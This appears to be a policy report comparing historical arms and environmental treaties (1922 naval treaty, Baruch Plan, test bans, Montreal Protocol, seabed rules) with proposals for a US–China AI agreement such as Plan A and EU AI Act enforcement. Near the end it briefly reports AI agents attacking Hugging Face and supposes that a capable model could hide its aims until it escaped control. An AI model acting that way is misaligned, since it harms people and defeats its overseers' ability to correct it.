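After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had the money to overtake it. According to a U.S. Navy history, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 plan would have added more than 50 first-line ships and put the American fleet ahead of the British one. Voters turned against Wilson's agenda in 1920, and his successor, Warren Harding, saw that arms limitation was popular.

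Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that nobody build capital ships, mainly battleships, for ten years. He also proposed that the powers scrap 1.8 million tons of them and named the ships, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference*. Nearly half of that tonnage was American, though 15 of the 30 American ships were unfinished.

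The 1922 naval treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The ratio among the first three was 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches. The three largest navies had six months to make most of their surplus ships unfit for combat and 18 months to finish scrapping them.

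Britain agreed to share the first place among navies that it had held alone for over a century, but it would probably have lost that place altogether in a race with a larger economy. The United States gave up the chance of a clear lead, though Congress might never have paid for the ships needed to gain it. Both countries kept their rank above Japan.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. In return, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain made the same promise about Hong Kong. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a limit would hold back the American fleet. The Americans had an unusual advantage in the bargaining because, according to the U.S. Army, their codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew the lowest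 ratio Japan would accept.

The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each power had to tell the others when it started and finished a replacement ship and how large the ship was. Foreign observers could easily count battleships but had no way to check a ship's tonnage, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers later exceeded their 10,000-ton limit. The treaty also limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the powers raced to build cruisers until a 1930 treaty closed most of that gap.

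Any of the five powers could end the Washington Naval Treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Finke surveyed this treaty and several others and found none that stated what had to be achieved before it ended. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and left further talks in January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they expected to win the naval race that followed. The limit on battleships lasted nearly 15 years, until Japan would no longer accept ranking third behind the United States and Britain.

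### The atomic bomb, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the country, told a new UN commission in June that the United States was ready to give them up. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. He said a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". He therefore wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them.

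Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates the authority, which surveys the world's uranium | A treaty bans making or using atomic bombs |
| Next | The authority takes over mines and plants in stages, with inspections | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
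| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | The parties set up a system of control |

Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for Congress, shows why neither order suited both governments. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and plants to outsiders while the United States still had the bomb. The Americans would not name a date for giving it up, and promised to do so only once the safeguards gave security to everyone. The advisers who drafted the original version pointed out that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead, because it would have all the working plants and the people who knew how to run them.

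The sequence the Soviets proposed would have removed the American lead at the start. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, warned colleagues that the Soviets would be the stronger power if the United States gave up its atomic monopoly in one step, because it had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

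Technical feasibility was a smaller obstacle. A UN committee of scientists found no reason in the available facts to think effective control impossible, although the Soviet member complained that the facts were incomplete and came mostly from the Americans. Baruch worried more that there would be little time to argue over a veto if a state broke the agreement. In the speech he estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Yet the United States had insisted on the same veto when it helped found the UN, because it would not let others send American forces into a war.

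In July 1946 Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, urged the president to negotiate a treaty with a firmer timetable, "a definite sequence of events", and warned that the talks were heading for deadlock. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) also asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not. Truman later asked him to resign.

On 30 December 1946, the UN commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. According to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

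A better timetable might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin started a crash programme to build the bomb, and documents from his files show that he approved a Soviet offer of international inspection in November 1946 while that programme continued. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying, some 40 years later, that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the failure had more than enough causes, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world.

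In 1946 the United States, then the leader, proposed a drastic limit on atomic weapons. But its plan would have preserved the American monopoly until nearly the last step and required the Soviet Union to stop before it had caught up. The Soviet refusal illustrates a follower's objection to a freeze more clearly than a leader's objection to limits.

### Nuclear tests, 1963 and 1996

By 1963 the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, although the Soviets had tested the largest bombs. The two governments had spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States wanted at least seven visits, and the Soviet Union offered three.

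The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were able to agree on limits to nuclear testing by leaving out the tests that were hard to check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect most of these with its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal as long as the debris stayed inside the testing country's borders.

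American officials argued that the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground nuclear tests, would protect the American lead. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators that underground testing was harder and more expensive, and that the United States had more experience of it. He argued that confining the Soviets to it would therefore slow them down and prolong American superiority. The military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up an active underground programme and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

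The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which had frightened the public in many countries, but it did not stop the arms race. The United States carried out roughly 700 of its 1,030 nuclear tests after signing it. France and China, which were behind and still had weapons to develop, refused to join.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would have stopped the underground tests too. It should have suited the United States, as the leader, even better, because it would have prevented other countries from gaining the experience it already had. By then the United States had the results of more than 1,000 tests, against 45 for China, and was spending billions of dollars on computers and laboratories to maintain its weapons without exploding them. The treaty also provided for a worldwide network of sensors and short-notice inspections (Kimball, 1999, *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*).

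The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one "present". Opponents argued that a rival could hide very small explosions, and that the United States might one day need to test whether its ageing warheads worked. These objections concerned the time available to respond to a rival and the quality of the American arsenal, but party loyalty also mattered, and only four Republicans voted in favour. Joe Biden, then a senator, told colleagues that the vote was about ending arms control in general. In the days before the vote, 62 senators had signed a letter asking their leaders to postpone it.

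The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and the Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was not a decision to resume. Opponents of the treaty said they still supported the testing moratorium, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report*. President Clinton promised to continue it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. American leaders were willing to observe the limit but not to be bound by it. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, an advocacy group, warned in *Senate Defeat of Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) that other countries would be tempted to start testing again. Over the next 20 years only North Korea carried out tests that outsiders could confirm, so an informal limit can hold for some time when the leading states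 see little to gain from breaking it.

### The ozone layer, 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States and western Europe made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest producer was the American company DuPont.

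The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments signed before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which British researchers had reported in 1985. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none.

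American officials had compared the costs and benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency's estimates, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reproduces in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), are in billions of 1985 dollars:

| American choice | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cut CFCs alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| Cut CFCs together with the other parties | 3,575 | 21 |

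Most of the estimated benefit came from avoided skin cancer deaths, many of them in the distant future, so the estimate depended on how officials valued those lives. But even if officials had overstated the benefit tenfold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone, so its participation condition was easy to meet. The treaty also brought in other countries, whose cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans.

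Chemical companies had resisted regulation of CFCs for years, but in 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group accepted international limits. An environmental group had sued the government to make it regulate CFCs, and a purely American rule would have left European competitors free to keep making them. DuPont also hoped to sell substitutes at higher prices, although it had none ready yet for most uses. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, so it stood to lose little if that hope proved wrong.

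Trade rules then made it costly to stay out. Parties had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that hoped to take over the business its competitors had given up would have been unable to sell to many of their customers.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production and trade, and mostly nobody inspects the factories. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and some factories later cheated on a larger scale. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists then used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Detection took about six years, which was tolerable because nobody can use CFCs to gain a sudden advantage over a rival.

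### The deep seabed, 1982 and 1994

In the 1970s mining companies hoped to collect lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper and cobalt from the floor of the Pacific. Only companies from a few industrial states had the technology, and American firms were prominent among them. Developing countries wanted a share, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave them one by declaring the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind".

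President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He accepted most of it, including its rules on navigation, but objected to the part on seabed mining. Twelve years later governments rewrote that part to bring in the industrial states.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A ceiling, partly to protect mines on land | No ceiling |
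| Technology | Companies had to sell it to the new seabed authority on request | No such duty |
| The authority's own mining company | Member states would help pay for its first mine | It starts with joint ventures, and states need not fund it |
| Votes | No guaranteed American seat on the authority's council | A seat for the world's largest economy at the time, the United States |
| Later changes | A conference could impose new mining rules on states that had not accepted them | No such conference |

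The 1982 rules threatened the leading states because they would have capped their companies' production and passed their technology to competitors. The 1994 agreement removed both threats. Developing countries had less to lose by accepting the changes, because metal prices had fallen and commercial mining had not begun. Compliance was never the main difficulty, since a mining ship has to stay over its site in the open sea for long periods, where others can see it.

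Germany joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement that revised the convention's seabed mining rules, and Clinton sent both to the Senate, but the full Senate has never voted on them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under a 1980 American law, including for international waters. The remaining American objections are mainly about sovereignty and payments to an international body. Other industrial states with similar commercial interests accepted the same terms, which supports the view that American domestic politics can block an agreement even after negotiators have removed most of the threat to the American lead.

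### What separates acceptance from refusal

| Limit | Who led | Effect on the lead | How others could check | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Britain, with the United States about to overtake it | Shared first place, with Japan still third | Counting ships | Both joined |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Monopoly kept until controls worked | International ownership and inspection | Proposed it, but rejected the Soviet order |
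| Partial test ban, 1963 | United States | Largely preserved | Each side's own instruments | Ratified |
| Full test ban, 1996 | United States | Largely preserved | Sensors and inspections | Signed, but the Senate refused |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | United States and western Europe | Little effect | Reports and air measurements | Ratified |
| Seabed rules, 1982 | A few industrial states | Production capped and technology shared | Watching ships | United States refused |
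| Seabed rules, 1994 | The same states | Largely preserved | Watching ships | Most joined; the United States signed but did not ratify |

Leading states tended to accept limits that left their rank intact. The partial test ban openly preserved that rank, and the naval treaty kept two powers above a third. The industrial states accepted the seabed rules after negotiators had removed most of the limit, so that case is mainly evidence of what leading states refuse.

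Preserving a state's lead did not guarantee that it would accept a limit, though. The 1996 test ban would have preserved an enormous American advantage in testing experience, but it fell 19 votes short in the US Senate. Britain, by contrast, accepted a treaty that ended its place as the sole leading naval power, because it expected to be in a worse position after a naval race.

Reagan refused the seabed rules but accepted the Montreal Protocol, so distrust of international bodies cannot explain both decisions. The seabed rules would have taken something from American companies and given their government little in return, while the ozone treaty offered Americans very large benefits at a low cost. Even a leader who distrusts international bodies can apparently accept limits when the expected gain is large enough and the affected companies stop objecting.

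The successful limits also left the leaders other ways to compete. Navies built cruisers instead of battleships, weapons designers tested underground, and chemical companies developed substitutes. These alternatives made the agreements easier to sign but also weakened them, especially the partial test ban. The Baruch Plan, which failed, would have closed nearly every route to a national bomb.

Visible compliance probably helped states accept limits, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. Outsiders could detect battleships, open-air nuclear tests and CFCs in the atmosphere without entering anyone's territory. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that intrusive inspection can itself be a threat. But seabed mining would also have been easy to monitor, and the United States still refused the 1982 rules.

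Five chosen cases cannot establish a general law. They are all famous, they differ in many ways at once, and in each the United States was a leader or about to become one, so a pattern may reflect American politics more than leadership. Adding a sixth case could change the conclusion. In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons, one of the most advanced programmes in the world, and in 1972 the United States signed a treaty that banned them without any inspections. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its programme. One could argue that the ban protected American rank because the United States kept nuclear weapons that poorer countries could not afford, but an argument this flexible can fit almost any limit that a leader accepts. Zaidi and Dafoe are similarly cautious about the Baruch Plan, treating it as a single observation in which one large shock might have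 changed the outcome, and they look for lessons in how people made decisions instead.

### Where AI differs

Governments owned the battleships and the bombs, and could cancel them by changing their own orders. Private companies build frontier AI, so a government that signed a limit would also need a law or some other way to make those companies comply. The closest parallel is the ozone treaty, which company interests helped. But DuPont was giving up a small part of its business and had something else to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more heavily on selling access to their best models.

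Economic incentives also work against limits on AI. The naval treaty saved taxpayers the cost of ships that earned nothing, and the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear in 1946. AI already has a large market, so a president who cares about growth has more reason to give up battleships than new models.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that more warheads add little military value once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, but they see no obvious level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If they are right, a leader would always have a reason to keep improving its AI, and small differences in capability would matter more to both sides. The danger from AI is also harder to picture. Delegates in 1946 had seen what two bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI agents have so far done nothing comparable.

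Some of their other contrasts are weaker now. In 2021 they considered great-power relations much less zero-sum than those between Washington and Moscow in 1946, and described AI as more public than early nuclear technology. Since then the United States has tightened its controls on chips, and leading American developers keep their strongest models in house for months. Both changes make the atomic case more relevant than it was in 2021.

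AI changes much faster than any of the earlier technologies. The naval treaty generally let a power replace a capital ship after 20 years, and it scheduled a conference on new technology for after its first eight years in force. Ending the treaty required two years' notice, which is more than twice as long as the present American lead over China in AI. Finding and reporting the rise in CFC-11 took six years, which would be far too slow for an AI agreement.

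Only part of AI development leaves physical traces that other countries could see. A data centre with 100,000 chips is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but what its chips are doing is much harder to see than a battleship, and better algorithms leave almost no trace. Developers would put more effort into whatever an AI treaty did not limit, as navies did with cruisers after 1922, and other countries would find it much harder to count than cruisers.

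The gap between the leading states is also wider in AI than it was in warships. Japan eventually rejected a naval treaty that allowed it 60% of the American tonnage. China has about 20% as much compute as the United States, so ceilings based on present shares would leave it with a far lower ratio than the one Japan rejected.

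## What terms could bring a leading state to sign?

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a treaty on AI. Environmental treaties have the same problem, and in the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett studied when they could be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving or cheating and no outsider would do better by joining. A threat to punish cheaters counts only if the other members would want to carry it out.

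Suppose that each country that accepts a limit loses 5, and that every country, including those that refuse, gains 2 for each one that accepts. If three countries accept, each gains 6 and loses 5. If one of them left, the other two would gain only 4 each, so they would drop the limit too. The country that left would end up with nothing, so it stays. With four members, any one of them could leave and still gain 6 from the other three, compared with a net gain of 3 if it stayed. The treaty is stable with three members whether the world has ten countries or 200.

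A small agreement is more promising for frontier AI than for the climate, where three countries can't do much. Two countries do nearly all frontier AI development, and either would probably resume if the other did. The threat of resuming restrains only a state that prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so a leader that prefers the race would need better terms to sign.

### Limits that preserve rank

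The most direct concession to a leading state is an unequal limit. Negotiators could set a higher limit on compute for the United States than for China, much as the 1922 naval treaty gave the largest fleets more tonnage, but China would have to accept second place.

In the earlier example, American officials put their chance of winning a race at 80% and Chinese officials put theirs at 40%. Each row of the next table shows an agreement that avoids the danger of a race, and each country's odds of eventually winning under it.

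| Odds under the agreement, US to China | Risk of catastrophe at which the US signs | Risk at which China signs |
|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | Any | 50% |
| 70:30 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 67:33 | 17% | 17% |
| 60:40 | 25% | Any |
| 50:50 | 37.5% | Any |

Dividing the odds more favorably for one government makes the other harder to satisfy. At the 15% risk used earlier, no division satisfies both, but at 17% a two-to-one division barely does. However, nobody knows what ratio of chips would produce those odds.

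Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better verification can't resolve this conflict between Washington and Beijing, because it does not change what either side gets.

### Payments, markets and shared benefits

The follower could also accept equal limits and compensate the leader. Suppose both governments agree that the odds in a race are 80 to 20 in the United States' favor and that the risk is 15%. An equal agreement is worth 1 to each, while racing is worth 1.36 to the United States and 0.34 to China. China could give the United States something worth 0.36 and still be 0.30 better off than in a race.

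China might offer a guaranteed supply of rare earths, the metals used in many electronics, or open its market to American AI services. Market access could also win over some of the companies that would otherwise lobby against a limit. But the concessions would have to be worth 0.36, which in this example is 18% of the value of winning, and if winning means lasting military dominance, no trade concession is worth nearly that much. Timing is also a problem. If China made its concessions in advance, the United States could accept them and resume racing, and if it made them in stages, American officials would worry that they might stop.

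The leader can also offer the follower benefits in return for accepting a lower rank. Friedman suggests relaxing export controls if China complies, which would address Beijing's main complaint. But a chip that runs a chatbot can also help train a new model, so the leader would give up some of the advantage that the unequal limit was supposed to protect. Sending the chips only to monitored data centres would reduce that risk, but it would also leave China dependent on American permission, which its leaders are trying to avoid.

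### Waiting for the other side to join

A government may fear being the only one bound by a limit it ratifies. A treaty can prevent this by taking effect only after named states have joined. In an example of the kind Barrett uses, no country has to act until three have ratified, so it is safe to ratify first.

The drawback of requiring named states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect is that each of them gets a veto, as with the 44 countries listed in the nuclear test ban. An AI treaty could name just the United States and China, but the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines also matter. Friedman expects South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to bargain for exemptions, access to technology and security guarantees. Taiwan would be especially hard to name because Beijing does not recognise it as a state.

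Such a clause also does nothing for a leader that would rather race. It could sign, enjoy the credit and never ratify.

### Expiry dates and the right to leave

A leader risks less by signing if it can get out again. Finke examined how nine earlier treaties handle this. (Finke gives the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty's text requires three.)

| Treaty | Duration | How a member can leave | What happened |
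|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, which ends it for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made permanent | Three months' notice | North Korea announced its exit in 2003, which many states dispute |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | No end date | Six months' notice | The United States left in 2002 |
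| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No end date | Three months' notice | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | A year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| START, on nuclear missiles and bombers, 1991 | 15 years | Six months' notice | Expired in 2009 |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | No end date | A year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left twice |
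| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | No end date | A year's notice | Nobody has left, but no nuclear power joined |

None of the nine sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly cover a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. An AI treaty needs criteria for ending it more than those treaties do, because a limit that makes sense today could become pointless if researchers learned to control much more powerful systems.

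Good criteria for relaxing a limit are hard to write. Governments could wait for a panel of experts to declare development safe, but they may not want to be bound by its opinion. They could wait for a period without serious incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. Finke therefore recommends deciding the criteria later. The limit would start at once and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

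If extraordinary events occurred, a member could leave earlier by giving four months' notice, which would free it from the treaty before an outsider could finish a new data centre. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction so far, although the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. The notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

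The calculation concerns outsiders, so Finke would drop the exit clause if none of them could realistically build frontier AI. An easy exit creates a different problem between the two leaders. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to prepare for a race against a country with about five times its compute. A fixed expiry date has a similar weakness, since companies could spend the last year stockpiling chips and ideas to use when the limit ends.

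### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a US–China agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Gan's model of a pause draws on it, but Plan A is mainly a controlled increase in AI capability, with pauses along the way. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with a deal and in 2030 without one.

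- In 2029 a newly elected American president makes a deal with China. Both countries declare their chips and temporarily stop training new models.
- In the early 2030s training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
- In the mid-2030s they pause again at AI about as good as the best human experts, and use it to work on making more powerful systems safe.
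- Around 2040, if they are confident that the work has succeeded, they allow superintelligence.

The inspection terms go well beyond anything either government has discussed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the project, said on a Lawfare podcast in August that auditors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would work inside every new training centre. Developers would have to publish their research and how they trained each model. Conversations with customers would stay private, in separate data centres where the connections between chips would be too slow to train models efficiently.

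Inspectors would also track new chips as they leave the factories. The project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips (Alexander, 2026, *Introducing Plan A*). The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo.

If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would destroy the data centres they had built under it. Each government would hold switches that could disable the other's new chips. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them. The project calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". It is meant to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal, so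 that neither gains by breaking it.

Under Plan A, the leader would give up most of its lead. In the scenario, the United States starts with ten times as much compute as China and has less than twice as much by 2040, while published research lets Chinese companies catch up on methods. Other countries get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. In return, the United States mainly gets a lower risk of catastrophe, so the plan depends on a president who thinks that risk is high. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project as expecting strong opposition from the leading AI companies. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

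### Would the two sides want it, and would it hold?

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, states have little reason to make sacrifices for a delay. Other critics accept the danger but doubt that the plan is politically feasible. Friedman argues that Plan A assumes America can direct industry as China does and China can be as open as America, though neither government has shown much sign of changing in this way.

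A forum post called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives in. Governments usually sign treaties partly to avoid settling disputes that way. A voting rule would be hard to agree on, because each country would worry about who held the deciding vote.

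The post also expresses doubt that China would feel it needed such an intrusive deal. China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and its leaders may not think that being eight months behind in AI is fatal. One of the plan's authors replied that the party falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, the United States would become more interested. This is reasonable and fits the participation condition. But in Gan's model, a pause is hardest to police when the countries are level, so a deal may be easiest to sign when it is hard to rely on.

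Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raises the most serious technical objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He argues that the plan could make a later race far more dangerous. In the scenario, world compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses an estimate that each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a year of progress would take about two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day. On the podcast, Kokotajlo guessed a factor of three instead of five, which gives about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. That is still very little time to respond.

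The treaty then depends on the threat to destroy new data centres quickly, and Davidson doubts that governments would do it. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own, which by then might support much of its economy. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but here the same fear would stop China from punishing the violation. In Barrett's terms, the threat is not credible and the treaty is not self-enforcing.

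Davidson would instead start by freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less compute for a sudden race, and governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them. The drawback is that rivals can steal or hide software more easily than hardware. Davidson still thinks the basic case for Plan A is sound, though he is unsure which version would be safer.

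### Starting with narrow bans

A leading state loses much less by agreeing to ban a use that nobody wants. Under the narrow ban that Amodei proposed at the Security Council, governments would forbid using AI to develop biological weapons. Before releasing a model, developers would test whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus and would block that help. American companies could keep building larger models, and both governments would be a little safer from terrorists.

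Even this would not affect the two countries equally. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can keep the safeguards in place, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. A strict ban might therefore stop Chinese developers from releasing their best open models while barely affecting OpenAI or Anthropic. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as help with testing or an exemption for weaker models.

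The stronger objection to narrow bans is that they may not lead to broader limits. A ban on one kind of misuse would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control, and governments might cite it as evidence that they had already dealt with AI. But officials would gain experience in agreeing on tests and checking the results, which they would need for any limit. Friedman favours such a gradual approach, with limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls for "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest but vital.

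Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. A law might require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. Because Chinese developers learn so much from American models, he expects the law to slow them as well. They could still narrow the gap, however, and a president who wants to keep the lead would probably insist that China commit first.

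### Would a serious accident help?

An accident could change officials' estimate of how dangerous a race would be, which matters most in these calculations. In the example above, if both governments put the risk at 15%, a rise to 17% would be enough for some agreement to suit them both. They probably start from a lower estimate, in which case it would have to rise by more.

Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people turn to whatever plans are available. There is some support for this. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Within a year of it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from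 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate of the chance of a race with no slowdown from 30% to 20%.

The same attack is also evidence for the opposing view. Two months later Trump still rejected international control, and he and Xi agreed on a way to warn each other. Governments responded similarly to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986. Within five months they adopted a convention on reporting accidents promptly, but it did not restrict reactor construction.

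A worse accident might make the leading state less willing to sign. If a Chinese model caused it, American officials could conclude that they needed a bigger lead, especially since Bessent already describes the lead as the best defence against such models. If nobody could establish the cause, each government might suspect an attack. And some failures may give no useful warning, because a capable model could hide its aims until people could no longer stop it.

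An accident would be most likely to help if it hurt both countries and both could verify what had happened. The incident channel could matter more for this than its modest terms suggest, provided the two governments agree in advance on what to report.

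## What can other countries do without the two leaders?

Countries other than the United States and China hold about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so a limit that applied only within their borders would leave most frontier development untouched. But they buy much of what American and Chinese developers sell, and a few of them make machines and parts needed to produce every leading AI chip. They can set conditions for selling in their markets, threaten to withhold supplies, or sign a treaty among themselves and hope that it changes what the leaders do.

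### Rules for the European market

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It also covers foreign providers if organisations in the EU use their systems' output, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A company that trains a model in Texas or Hangzhou must therefore follow European rules when it offers the model in Paris.

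The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. It places heavier duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must deal with risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company that meets these duties can still train a model with 100 times as many calculations as the threshold.

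The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, order changes and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion would face a fine of at most €1.2 billion, so losing access to the market could be the larger threat.

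In late August the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers. Some were about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not said which companies received the safety questions, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

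The Act has less control over what developers do before a release. It generally exempts research and development on models that are not yet on the market, and leading American developers often keep their best models in house for months. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Developers can also decline to sell in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text from the EU, saying the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

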